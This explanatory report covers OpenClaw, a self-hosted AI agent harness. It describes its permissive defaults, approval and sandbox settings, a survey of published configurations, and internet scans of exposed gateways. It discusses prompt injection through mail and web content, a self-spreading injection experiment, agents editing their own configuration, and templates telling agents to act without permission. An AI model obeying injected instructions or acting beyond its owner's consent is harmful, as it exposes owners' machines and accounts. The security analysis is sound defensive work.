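# How people run OpenClaw and similar self-hosted AI agents, and how release evaluations differ

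## What OpenClaw is and which settings its owner chooses

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a large language model act on its owner's computer and online accounts. The owner installs it, connects it to a messaging service such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or Discord, and sends it tasks as chat messages. OpenClaw calls a separate language model, usually over the internet from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts. Software of this kind is called a harness, and the model it calls is its backend model. OpenClaw's owner can change the backend model by editing a line of text.

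Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic then complained about its trademark, because the new name resembled that of its chatbot, Claude. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. In mid-February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By 2 March the code had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, and users had made 47,700 copies of it to modify. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. Its formal number is 2026.8.1. OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month, which makes it easier to date a default setting.

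### From a chat message to a command

Suppose the owner writes on Telegram, "Find the March invoice and send it to my accountant." Telegram is the channel, the service through which the agent receives and sends messages. The message goes to the gateway, the OpenClaw process that stays running on the host machine. The gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent and identifies the session, or conversation, the message belongs to. The owner's direct chats normally share one main session, while every group chat has its own.

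Next the gateway assembles the text that the model will read. It combines the new message and the earlier conversation with the workspace files, which are plain text files holding the agent's instructions and memory. OpenClaw creates a set of these automatically, including AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md and HEARTBEAT.md, unless the owner switches that off. Another, MEMORY.md, holds the agent's notes for later. The agent can usually edit all of these files, so a note from one task can affect what the model does in the next. The gateway also adds skills, which are folders containing instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular task, such as using a mail program from the command line.

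The gateway sends all this to the backend model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file, running a shell command or opening a web page. If the settings permit the tool, OpenClaw runs it, by default directly on the host, and sends the result back to the model. The model may then return another tool request. For the invoice, it might search the mail folder, open two attachments, and then run a command that sends one of them. The loop ends when the model returns ordinary text, which the gateway posts to Telegram.

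The search in the mail folder also gives the model messages from strangers, in the same stream of text as the owner's request. If the model wrongly obeys an instruction in one of these messages, that is a prompt injection. The settings mostly determine what the injected instruction can do.

### The settings file

Owners make most of the choices in one file, openclaw.json, in a hidden folder of their home directory. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the file is optional, and the program uses "safe defaults" without it. OpenClaw's *Configuration reference* describes every field as optional too, with safe defaults for any that are omitted. It is debatable whether the defaults on commands and isolation are safe.

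The gateway will not start if the configuration file contains an unknown key or an invalid value, so a misspelt safety setting is not silently ignored. The gateway watches the file while it runs and applies changes automatically. Agents as well as owners can make these changes. OpenClaw's developers instruct agents to look up a setting's exact definition before editing the configuration, which means they expect agents to edit their own.

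**Host machine and channels.** OpenClaw has no default host, so the owner chooses where to install it. Community guides describe using a Mac mini bought for the purpose, a rented virtual server or a Cloudflare deployment, and an everyday laptop also works. The owner can pair other machines, which OpenClaw calls nodes, and have the agent run commands on them. An instance is exposed if its gateway answers connections from the public internet, even if it requires a password. Sources disagree about which network address the gateway listens on by default. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration Reference* for version 2026.2.26, each channel in that version started as soon as the settings file contained a section for it. The owner can restrict who may write to the agent and can make it respond in group chats only when someone mentions it.

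**Shell commands and approvals.** An approval is a setting that makes the agent wait for the owner's consent before it runs a command. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five modes for commands on the host:

| Mode | What happens when the model asks to run a command |
| --- | --- |
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on the owner's list; otherwise OpenClaw refuses without asking |
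| ask | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise a person decides |
| auto | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise a second model reviews it and can pass it to a person |
| full | It runs without a prompt |

The last row is the shipped default. In version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed no-approval operation, nicknamed "YOLO", as the default host behaviour unless the owner tightened it. Version 2.0 kept this default, and the later edition of *Exec approvals* still lists full permission on the gateway machine and on nodes, with prompts off. The fallback, which is the rule for a command that needs consent when nobody can be reached, changed from "full", listed as part of the no-approval default in the 2026.5.7 edition, to "deny" in the later one. This makes little difference to an owner who keeps the other defaults, because the fallback is seldom needed when prompts are off.

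OpenClaw recommends auto mode for coding agents but does not make it the default. *Safer Than YOLO*, an OpenClaw blog post, introduced the mode as opt-in and stated, "We are not changing the default today." The post argued for protecting people "without taking away operator choice" and left open a safer default later. In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the command, its arguments, the working directory and some related details, with a prompt to treat all of it as untrusted data. The owner can choose a stronger model for reviewing than for the agent. When OpenClaw announced the mode, the reviewer could approve only a single low-risk command, and everything else went to a person. According to later documentation, the reviewer can also approve some medium-risk commands, or refuse a command and give the agent the reason.

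The stricter modes also have gaps. An owner who puts the Python interpreter on the allowlist has, in effect, allowed any Python code the model passes to it on the command line. A setting called strictInlineEval requires approval for the forms of inline code it recognises, but it is off by default. Approval also does not limit what a command does once it runs. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, and states that they are not a boundary between users and do not make the file system read-only.

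**Sandbox and file access.** A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, that keeps the agent's commands and file changes off the host machine. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, according to both an edition of *Sandboxing* from before version 2.0 and the newer sandbox page of *Configuration*. With the sandbox off, shell commands and the tools that read, write and edit files run on the host, so the agent can reach roughly what the user account running it can reach.

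An owner who wants isolation has two further modes. "All" runs every session in a sandbox. "Non-main" sandboxes group chats and other side sessions but leaves the owner's main chat on the host. "Non-main" suits an owner who worries about what other people in a group might ask for, but it doesn't protect against a malicious e-mail that the agent opens during the main chat.

Once switched on, the sandbox is fairly tight. In the pre-2.0 edition, OpenClaw uses Docker, a common container program, and gives the container no network connection and an empty workspace in place of the agent's real one. It also blocks mounting of sensitive locations, such as the folder with the owner's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Software installs fail without a network, and the standard image lacks Node, a runtime that many skills need. An owner who wants a useful agent will therefore be tempted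 to loosen the restrictions or go back to running the agent on the host. The gateway always runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool the owner has marked "elevated". OpenClaw documented the same exception for elevated tools in version 2026.6.9. The developers say the sandbox "is not a perfect security boundary".

**Skills.** Users install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, or write their own. By default, an agent may use every skill it has unless the owner lists the permitted ones. An empty list for an agent permits none. The security advice is to treat skill folders as trusted code. Plugins, which are add-ons that run inside the gateway process, need even more trust. OpenClaw warns before it installs a plugin from an arbitrary source but treats ClawHub packages as trusted, although auditors have found malicious skills there.

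**Backend and fallback models.** The owner chooses a primary model and can add a chain of fallbacks for when it is unavailable. An example in OpenClaw's settings documentation pairs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax. A fallback inherits the agent's tools and permissions, so if the first provider has an outage, a quite different model can handle the same request with the same access. Some owners keep everything on their own hardware by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer. The owner can also set separate models for images, reviewing commands and scheduled wake-ups.

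**Heartbeat and scheduled jobs.** A heartbeat is a timed wake-up in which the agent checks for work without being asked. Before version 2.0, it was on by default. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives an interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who sign in with an Anthropic account token, and does not limit wake-ups to daytime. At each wake-up, the gateway prompts the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in the workspace, and to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. If the file contains only headings or blank lines, OpenClaw skips the run to save money. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

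Running an agent all day is expensive because providers bill by the token, or word fragment. By OpenClaw's estimate, each heartbeat (wake-up) uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the full conversation history, which is the default, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts from a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens with the history and at most 240,000 without it.

These runs also sent no message to any outside channel by default, so an agent could work through the night and report nothing. Because commands also run without an approval prompt by default, an agent that reads the inbox at three in the morning can run a command then with nobody watching. Later versions have moved heartbeats into a general automation system, and OpenClaw warns that migrated heartbeats can deliver the same update repeatedly and no longer skip a run when there is nowhere to send the result.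 The same system handles ordinary scheduled jobs, such as a morning news summary, which can run in their own new sessions.

### An example for a home computer

The example file below combines settings from OpenClaw's documentation into a plausible setup for one person with a computer at home. It is not any particular user's file. The program ignores comments, which follow two slashes.

```json5
{
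  agents: {
    defaults: {
      workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace",      // instructions and memory
      model: {
        primary: "anthropic/claude-opus-4-6",  // backend model
        fallbacks: ["minimax/MiniMax-M2.7"],   // if the first is unavailable
      },
      skills: ["github", "weather"],           // only these two skills
      sandbox: {
        mode: "non-main",                      // isolate group chats only
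        scope: "session",                      // one container per session
        workspaceAccess: "none",               // hide the real workspace
      },
    },
  },
  channels: {
    whatsapp: { allowFrom: ["+15555550123"] }, // the owner's own number
  },
  tools: {
    exec: { mode: "ask" },                     // a person reviews new commands
  },
}
```

With this file, the owner can message OpenClaw from their phone to ask for a backup of the photo folder. The number matches, the message belongs to the main session, and the backup command will run on the real machine. The command is not yet on the allowlist, so OpenClaw first asks for permission, which the owner can grant once or always. Since version 2026.8.1, "always" covers only that exact command in that exact folder, so OpenClaw will ask again if the backup command changes even slightly.

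If the owner uses the agent from a family group chat, the session runs in a container with no access to the photos or the internet. When Anthropic's service is down, the agent switches to MiniMax's model in both places, with the same permissions.

Much of the protection in this example comes from the skills line and the sandbox and tools blocks. The file is still valid without them, but the agent can then use every skill it has, works on the host in every chat, and runs commands without asking. The example sets no heartbeat because the place for that setting has moved between versions. An owner who copies from an old guide may well have to run OpenClaw's repair command, doctor, before the gateway will start.

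### Related programs and hosted versions

Several other harnesses do much the same job with different defaults, so a finding about OpenClaw does not automatically apply to them. Hermes Agent, from the American company Nous Research, scans a skill when the user installs it. The user also starts its heartbeat. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that gives the current conversation one recurring instruction, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes, which runs only when that conversation is idle. The two programs can differ less in practice than in their defaults, since people bring their old settings with them. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes an installer that looks for an existing OpenClaw folder and offers to import the setup, including stored credentials.

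NanoClaw runs its agents in containers by design, so its users start with the isolation that an OpenClaw owner has to switch on. ZeroClaw is a separate implementation written in Rust. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, an isolated runtime that OpenClaw owners can also choose as a sandbox.

Hosted versions take some of the choices away from the user, because the provider supplies the machine and can set its own policy. One example is KiloClaw, a hosted OpenClaw from the company Kilo. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* gives "deny" as the default, so the agent cannot run any host command until the user has written an allowlist. OpenClaw itself ships with the opposite default, although the settings have the same names. In China, developers have adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models and domestic messaging apps, and Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on it. Users of such services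 may never see a settings file. Since March 2026, the Chinese government has restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing security.

### Release evaluations and system cards

The developers of the backend models, or their partners, also test each model around its release. These tests are called release evaluations, and the developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards. Some of these tests require only text responses. Others run the model in a harness with tools and record what it does, which is closer to how an OpenClaw agent works. But the testers still choose the harness, the tools and whether anybody approves the model's actions. On a home computer, the owner makes those choices or keeps the defaults, and can later replace the model without changing anything else.

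## Published configuration files: shell access, sandboxes and approvals

Some owners publish their openclaw.json on GitHub, where anyone can see which defaults they changed. For *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected every such file in GitHub's public index on 27 April 2026. Most of the paper concerns an experiment with a self-spreading prompt injection, and they wanted the files to see how many owners had the protections that worked against it. The search returned 104 files from 88 repositories (project folders). They classed 49 as templates for others to copy, 36 as user backups (settings someone had run and then saved) and 14 as active deployments. The other five were not JSON files. After they removed duplicates and files their program could not parse, 82 remained.

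They checked each file for shell command restrictions, the sandbox, and gateway authentication, meaning a password or similar check on whoever connects.

| Kind of file | Files | Restricts commands | Sandbox setting found | Sets gateway authentication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Templates (total minus the rows above) | 32 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
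| All | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that owners "protect the wrong boundary". Authentication stops strangers from connecting to the gateway, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection, which reaches the model in a message or web page after the session has passed that check. They believe the owners of the 29 backups with authentication and no other protection had thought about security but were still open to the attack.

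Some owners may not have made that choice themselves. In the installation guide for openskynet, a modified copy of OpenClaw, the owner pastes a token into the control page after the setup script finishes, which suggests that the script creates one. If OpenClaw's own setup did the same, many of the 29 owners may have kept what it wrote.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all owners restrict commands, and that the 36 backups are a random sample of owners. The probability that none of the 36 has a restriction is then (1 − *p*)^36. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the *p* at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

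(1 − *p*)^36 = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/36) ≈ 0.097

A count of 0 in 36 is therefore compatible with up to 9.7% of owners restricting commands, the same limit that Zhang and colleagues report. For the 14 deployments, the limit is 23%, and pooling the two groups lowers it to 7.1%. OpenClaw's telemetry showed more than 40,000 active instances in April, and 7.1% of 40,000 would be about 2,800 agents. So the files are much better evidence that few owners restrict commands than that none do.

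Authentication is the only item on which backups and deployments clearly differ. It appears in 29 of 36 backups (interval about 64% to 92%) and 2 of 14 deployments (about 2% to 43%). The gap is too wide to put down to chance, but the files don't show the reason for it. Some deployments may have had no authentication, while others may have received a password another way, such as through a variable in the script that starts the gateway. Tests of running gateways are better evidence on this than settings files.

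These limits assume that each file is an independent draw. The 104 files came from 88 repositories, so some owners contributed more than one, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

### The key that turns the sandbox on

The sandbox column has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues give the setting they looked for as tools.sandbox, and in OpenClaw's documentation that key does not turn the sandbox on. The switch is agents.defaults.sandbox.mode. OpenClaw's settings page uses tools.sandbox only for a list of the tools to allow or deny in the sandbox. This fragment has both:

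```json5
{
  agents: { defaults: { sandbox: { mode: "all" } } },    // turns the sandbox on
  tools: { sandbox: { tools: { deny: ["browser"] } } },  // limits tools inside it
}
```

An owner who wrote only the first line would have a fully sandboxed agent, and a search for tools.sandbox would miss it. A recent renaming does not explain the mismatch, because the line-by-line history of OpenClaw's sandbox guide shows agents.defaults.sandbox on 9 January 2026, over three months before the survey. The edition of the guide shipped with version 2026.6.9 still has it, along with a separate setting for individual agents. An owner also could not have used a line such as "tools.sandbox: true" instead, because the gateway does not start with an invalid value.

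If the search was literal, it would have returned 0 of 36 even if all 36 owners had sandboxed everything but left the tool list unedited.

Zhang and colleagues may have used the right key throughout and shortened its name to tools.sandbox in the paper. In their experiment, they describe switching the sandbox on through tools.sandbox and report that the agent's file changes then stayed inside a Docker container, which should not have happened without the real switch. Searching the same files for agents.defaults.sandbox.mode could settle the matter quickly. Until then, the 0% is best treated as unconfirmed. A low figure would not be surprising, because the sandbox is off by default and blocks the network once it is on, but the survey may not have measured it.

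### Shell commands and approvals

The zeros for shell commands are more reliable. The main key in that search, tools.exec.security, was the correct one at the time. OpenClaw's documentation of 17 April, ten days before the survey, confirms that the default for files without that key was already to run shell commands without approval.

Backups from older versions are harder to interpret. OpenClaw's approvals page from the same date describes running without approval as "now the default host behavior", which implies that the default was once stricter. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 interrupted them, or about one every two days. A backup could come from any release up to the day of the search, and the survey groups files by type, not version. Some of the 36 owners may therefore have had a stricter policy than the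 same file would give them today.

The search also left out tools.exec.ask, which controls whether the agent waits for approval before running a command. The three keys it covered were tools.exec.security, which can impose an allowlist or a ban, and two lists of denied tools or commands. According to OpenClaw, setting tools.exec.ask to "always" brings up a prompt for every command, and an owner can combine it with a security value of "full". The survey would class that owner as having no restriction, although the agent could not run any command without approval. The zeros are therefore much weaker evidence about approvals than about allowlists and bans.

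Owners could also restrict commands in places that a search of openclaw.json doesn't reach. At the time of the survey, OpenClaw kept a second set of rules in exec-approvals.json, a file on the machine that ran the commands. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 7 May, commands run without prompts only if both files permit it, so an owner could tighten the second file without changing the first. Probably few owners did this, because the April documentation advised those who wanted approvals to tighten both. Owners could also use a tool profile, which is a ready-made selection of tools. OpenClaw's example is a messaging profile that leaves out the shell tool, so the agent can't run commands whatever the approval rules are.

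### Who publishes a settings file

The 50 backups and deployments amount to roughly one in 800 of the instances active that month, and their owners selected themselves. Someone who keeps settings in a public repository knows how to use version control and is probably a programmer. This could bias the results in either direction. Programmers are more likely to know what a container is and to set one up. But an openclaw.json can include the owner's phone number and a list of connected accounts, and a person careful enough to restrict the shell may also be careful enough not to publish that. The sample probably includes no customers of hosted services.

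Much of an agent's isolation can also come from outside the configuration file. openskynet's guide describes an installation in which the gateway itself runs in a Docker container. The agent's sandbox is a separate option that the owner requests before running the setup script. If the script can't finish setting up the sandbox, it sets the mode back to "off", so an owner who asked for a sandbox can end up with a configuration file that has none. The survey recorded no sandbox in any of its seven templates for Docker installations.

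An agent in such a container, or on a dedicated Mac mini, cannot reach the documents on its owner's everyday laptop unless the owner connects the two. Its openclaw.json may be identical to that of an agent running on the laptop. The protection is only partial, because the agent still has access to its owner's mail and messaging accounts and can rewrite its own workspace files, which are in the container with it.

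Zhang and colleagues accept part of this in their discussion of limitations, noting that operators may enable approval lists or restrict file writes, which would leave fewer agents vulnerable in practice. This is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that nobody enables the sandbox. A safer conclusion is that, in April 2026, people who published their settings usually left the shell unrestricted in openclaw.json.

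### Safety rules in SOUL.md templates

Owners can also write rules in prose in SOUL.md, the workspace file that describes the agent's personality and values. OpenClaw relies on the model to follow these rules and does not enforce them the way it enforces an allowlist.

Zhang and colleagues downloaded all 393 SOUL.md files in the two largest community collections, awesome-openclaw-agents and soulhub, and scanned them automatically for security language. The scan found it in 177 files (45%). Typical examples were instructions never to log API keys (the passwords programs use to access online services) and to refuse to discuss matters outside the agent's subject. The 45% figure overstates how many files address the risks of shell access, because it counts instructions to decline off-topic questions. However, an automatic scan can miss rules with unusual wording.

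Some commonly used templates urge caution with lines such as "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." This is a loose approval rule, because the model decides when it is in doubt. Other owners tell the agent to act without asking. The paper gives "default to action, not permission" as an example of a common instruction in workspace files, but does not count how often it occurs.

The survey is inconsistent about whether any template tells the agent to protect its own configuration files from changes that other agents request. Zhang and colleagues state that none does, but in an earlier passage they describe such a rule and put its use at "fewer than 5" of the 393.

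Neither collection includes an openclaw.json. Adopting one of these templates gives the agent a character, and perhaps some advice on discretion, but doesn't change its shell access or sandbox settings. The number of people using each template is unknown, so 45% of templates could correspond to a much larger or smaller share of agents.

### Complaints about approvals

People were using approvals in the spring of 2026, and some had problems with them. Zhang and colleagues identified fourteen GitHub issues (public bug reports and requests) about failures in the approval system between February and April, and they describe three of them.

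In issue #23276, an owner chose "Always Allow" for whoami, a harmless command that prints the current user's name. OpenClaw added /bin/zsh to the allowlist. Because /bin/zsh is a shell, a program that runs other commands, approving whoami allowed every other command too. The only obvious sign for the owner would have been that the prompts stopped.

Issue #59079 concerned the reverse problem. In version 2026.3.31, setting security to "full" had no effect, so restrictions presumably still applied to owners who had chosen to run without them.

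The owner in issue #58259 estimated that approvals added 20 to 30 minutes of work a day. If each prompt took fifteen seconds to read and answer, that would be 80 to 120 prompts a day. The owner then "downgraded", in the paper's word. In context this seems to mean switching to a looser setting, though it could mean going back to an older version of the program.

Zhang and colleagues take the issues as evidence that owners abandon security when it takes effort, and that doing nothing is easiest. The evidence is thin, because only one of the three issues they describe has an owner giving up on approvals because of the effort, and people for whom approvals work have little reason to file a report. The explanation is still believable, and the shipped default makes doing nothing even easier. The issues also help in interpreting the survey's zeros, because they come from owners who had encountered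 the approval system during the same months, and the survey could easily have missed such owners because of its choice of keys.

Version 2.0's narrower rule for "always" should prevent a repeat of the whoami case, but "always" consents saved before that version stop working after the upgrade, according to OpenClaw's documentation, and owners have to grant them again as needed. The documentation also describes a preset called "cautious" that tightens the rules. It requires an allowlist, asks about anything not on it, and refuses if nobody can answer. The owner can apply it with one command after stopping the gateway, and can remove the prompts just as easily with a preset called "yolo".

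### The sandbox default in version 2.0

Zhang and colleagues recommended that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on and make owners opt out. Version 2.0 came out four months after their survey, but OpenClaw's main documentation site still listed "off" as the default on 7 September, a week after the release. The page's sample file sets the sandbox to "non-main", which sandboxes group chats, but owners who don't set a value get no sandbox. OpenClaw states that the values marked as defaults on the page are the ones the program actually uses.

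Owners who turn the sandbox on can now choose between Docker, Podman (a similar container program), Nvidia's OpenShell and a remote machine. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed chats share one container. Two group chats with the same agent are therefore isolated from the host but not from each other, unless the owner sets the scope to "session". The isolated web browser is a separate option and is also off by default.

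The release had stricter requirements for authentication. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that setup now stops before changing anything if a network installation would expose OpenClaw without authentication. Authentication was the only protection that most of the surveyed backups already had.

It also added finer controls for owners who look for them. @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ*, an article in the Japanese trade press, lists a permission mode for each session and an option to confine the agent's file access to its workspace. An owner can also approve a particular operation once for repeated use, and OpenClaw asks again if the job changes. This might have saved the owner in issue #58259 some time each day.

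@IT also describes a new first-time setup that finds the owner's existing AI subscriptions and begins with a conversation, leaving the remaining settings for later. The defaults therefore matter more than they did in April, because a newcomer can have a working agent before seeing any shell or sandbox settings.

A repeat of the April search would need to look for different configuration keys. OpenClaw's preferred setting is now tools.exec.mode, rather than the older pair for security and prompts, and its repair command converts old files where an exact equivalent exists. OpenClaw has also moved the host's approval rules from exec-approvals.json into a database. Owners are less likely to publish a database than a short text file, so future surveys may reveal even less about how people supervise their agents.

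## Internet scans of where agents are hosted and who can reach them

Internet scans cover tens of thousands of agents, compared with 82 settings files in the GitHub survey, but they provide much less information about each one. A scan can show that a gateway can be reached from the public internet, whose network it is on and sometimes how old the software is, but not whether the sandbox is on or which accounts the agent can use.

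### How a scan finds a gateway

A port is a number that distinguishes the services running at one network address. OpenClaw's gateway serves a browser-based control page for the owner on port 18789, unless the owner picks another port. A scanner tries that port at every public address. If something answers, the scanner requests the page and compares the response with known features of OpenClaw. It doesn't have to log in, because the gateway sends the page before it requires a password.

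The easiest feature to check is the page title, which is "Clawdbot Control", "Moltbot Control" or "OpenClaw Control", depending on the version. Scanners also use the site icon, the headers sent with the page and the names of its script files, which change from release to release. For *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io searched one database using several of these features. A search for the titles on any port returned 17,590 results. Searches on OpenClaw's usual ports for the page's contents, script files or headers each returned between 6,801 and 8,260.

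The restriction on ports accounts for most of that difference. Only 47.3% of the gateways Hunt.io found by title were on port 18789. Another 49% were on ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for websites, probably because many owners had put an ordinary web server in front of the gateway.

Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, found in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that most of the exposed instances it could reach still required a token before a visitor could do anything. The token works like a password, and a scanner that stops at the control page can't determine how strong it is. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, found that his own installation accepted the single letter "a" as a token. He did not try to enter other people's gateways, so his scan doesn't show what share of them have weak tokens.

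### Counts from January to May 2026

Cruz works for Bitsight, a security company that probed port 18789 across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* gives the exact totals for those two dates. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, announced more than 40,000 instances after its first 24 hours of scanning. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* breaks that number down. Constantinescu (2026) reported a much higher number on 12 February in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The March count comes from a search of Censys's data in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

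| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Count | Unit and method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January | Bitsight | 679 | Instances on port 18789 that day |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with a Clawdbot or Moltbot title, on any port |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | 17,470 | Pages with any of the three titles, on any port |
| 8 February | Bitsight | 31,674 | Distinct instances on port 18789 at any time since 27 January |
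| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 24,034 | Title matches, from an early search |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Icon matches, at 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Product matches on four OpenClaw ports, from scans since the previous day |

People have also quoted a total of over 500,000 for March and, for May, about 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye, two more search engines for connected machines. It is hard to tell what these figures count without the queries behind them. CyberDesserts got a far lower number from Shodan in March, a small fraction of the Censys count, so the two Shodan searches presumably used different criteria.

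### Why the counts differ

Cruz describes Bitsight's figure of 31,674 exposed instances as a cumulative total over 13 daily scans. TechTarget's wording, that the number "climbed to" 31,674, wrongly suggests that all of them were online on 8 February. The total would include a server that someone rented for an afternoon and then deleted. If Bitsight told instances apart by their addresses, a machine that changed address would count twice.

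SecurityScorecard's scan found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or 1.4 per address. One gateway can produce two matches if it answers directly on port 18789 and also through a web server on port 443. Techzine reports that only 23,505 of the instances showed an active control panel. The scan's total therefore depends on whether one counts instances, addresses or instances with active control panels.

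Part of the later rise to 135,000 must have come from how SecurityScorecard scanned and counted. Its researcher Jeremy Turner attributes the growth to adoption, and more people were certainly installing OpenClaw that month. However, Constantinescu describes the figure as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. Bitsight's cumulative total had grown by about 2,600 instances a day, so owners are unlikely to have set up tens of thousands of new gateways within hours. More likely, SecurityScorecard covered more of the internet, added new ways of recognising OpenClaw or kept adding to a running total.

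Page titles also go out of date. Censys searched for the Clawdbot and Moltbot titles one day after the project became OpenClaw, so its query missed the newest installations. This probably made little difference, since only 8.8% of the gateways in Hunt.io's data had the new title a few days later. Anyone who reused the query in the summer would have missed most new users.

Scan counts include an unknown number of decoys. Security researchers set up fake gateways to find out who attacks them, and a good fake matches the fingerprint that scanners use to identify real gateways. Cruz quotes one team whose decoy on port 18789 received its first probes within minutes.

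CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53% between February and the end of March, from 135,000 to 63,070. This conclusion is weak because it compares two companies' scans, and the March search covered only OpenClaw's own ports. If 47.3% of gateways were still on port 18789, as in Hunt.io's data, the 63,005 found there would correspond to about 133,000 on all ports, and the fall would almost disappear. This estimate is rough because Hunt.io's share was two months old and one gateway can answer on two ports. Comparing only Censys's scans gives a threefold rise since 31 January, although their queries also differ.

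Other evidence makes a large fall doubtful. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second wave of adoption in March, when traffic from Chinese addresses rose by 1,436% in a month. Some owners probably closed their ports after the warnings in February, but these counts can't show how many.

The 63,070 exposed instances also outnumber the roughly 40,000 active ones that OpenClaw's telemetry recorded in April. This is probably partly because the telemetry misses installations and partly because the scan includes gateways that nobody uses any more. Dividing one number by the other would therefore not give the share of agents that are exposed.

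### Cloud servers and home computers

Hunt.io looked up the networks of 2,500 addresses and found 98.6% of them at cloud or hosting companies. Twenty were on internet providers' networks and 16 on business connections. Hunt.io does not explain how it chose the 2,500, so the percentage may not hold for all 17,470 instances. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be only about half a percentage point.

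A few companies host most exposed gateways in these scans, but the largest host differs between scans. DigitalOcean hosted 35.2% of the addresses Hunt.io found, Alibaba 26.4% and Tencent 12.3%. In SecurityScorecard's data from the following week, Alibaba led with 45%. Censys found at least 30% on Alibaba's cloud but warned that its own view of the internet had probably influenced the figure. By 31 March, Tencent hosted about 14,000 of the 63,070 instances, Alibaba about 12,000 and Baidu 5,400, so these three Chinese companies together hosted about half.

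Cruz attributes the popularity of rented servers to their price, about five dollars a month, and to recommendations from online influencers. The technology sector, which includes hosting companies, was the largest in his data. He also found instances on networks belonging to healthcare, finance, insurance and government organisations. An address on such a network does not show that the organisation approved the agent, since one employee may have been trying it out.

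These scans miss most home computers because a home router normally drops unsolicited incoming connections unless someone sets it to forward them. An agent on a Mac mini can still work behind such a router by making outgoing connections to Telegram and the model provider. Community posts that Cruz saw suggest that many people bought Mac minis for OpenClaw, but very few of those machines would appear in a scan.

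Suppose 100,000 agents run at home and 100,000 on rented servers, and that one in 1,000 home agents and one in ten server agents is exposed. A perfect scan would find 100 agents at home and 10,000 on servers, so 99% of the exposed agents would be on servers even though half of all agents run at home. Hunt.io's 98.6% is therefore good evidence of where exposed agents run, but we can infer almost nothing from it about where people usually run OpenClaw.

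Scans also miss many agents that careful owners run on rented servers. According to Censys, OpenClaw's documentation recommended reaching a remote gateway through SSH, an encrypted connection to the server, rather than opening the gateway's port. Many owners reportedly used Cloudflare Tunnel, which passes visitors to the agent through Cloudflare's network. Censys found no authoritative count of these setups.

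Many of the exposed machines also run other services. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of them but could not tell whether the databases contained real data. One gateway in Malaysia ran on a network storage device that also offered remote desktop access and a VPN. If the agent works directly on the host, as it does by default, it may be able to reach whatever else the owner keeps there.

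### The default address

The dispute over the gateway's default address is mostly about containers. A gateway listening on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the same machine. One listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is connected to, which on a rented server usually includes the public internet. Techzine, following SecurityScorecard, reported that OpenClaw automatically uses 0.0.0.0. Censys describes the default as local only, and so does GitLab's security advisory database, in an entry on versions up to 2026.2.9.

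Censys and GitLab are right that OpenClaw uses loopback by default when it is installed directly on a machine. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a third-party check of SecurityScorecard's claims against the code of version 2026.2.6-3, quotes the line that selects loopback when the owner hasn't chosen a setting. The analysis is sympathetic to OpenClaw, but anyone can check the line. OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* (2026) gives the same default for version 2026.2.15, and OpenClaw's settings reference still listed it in September.

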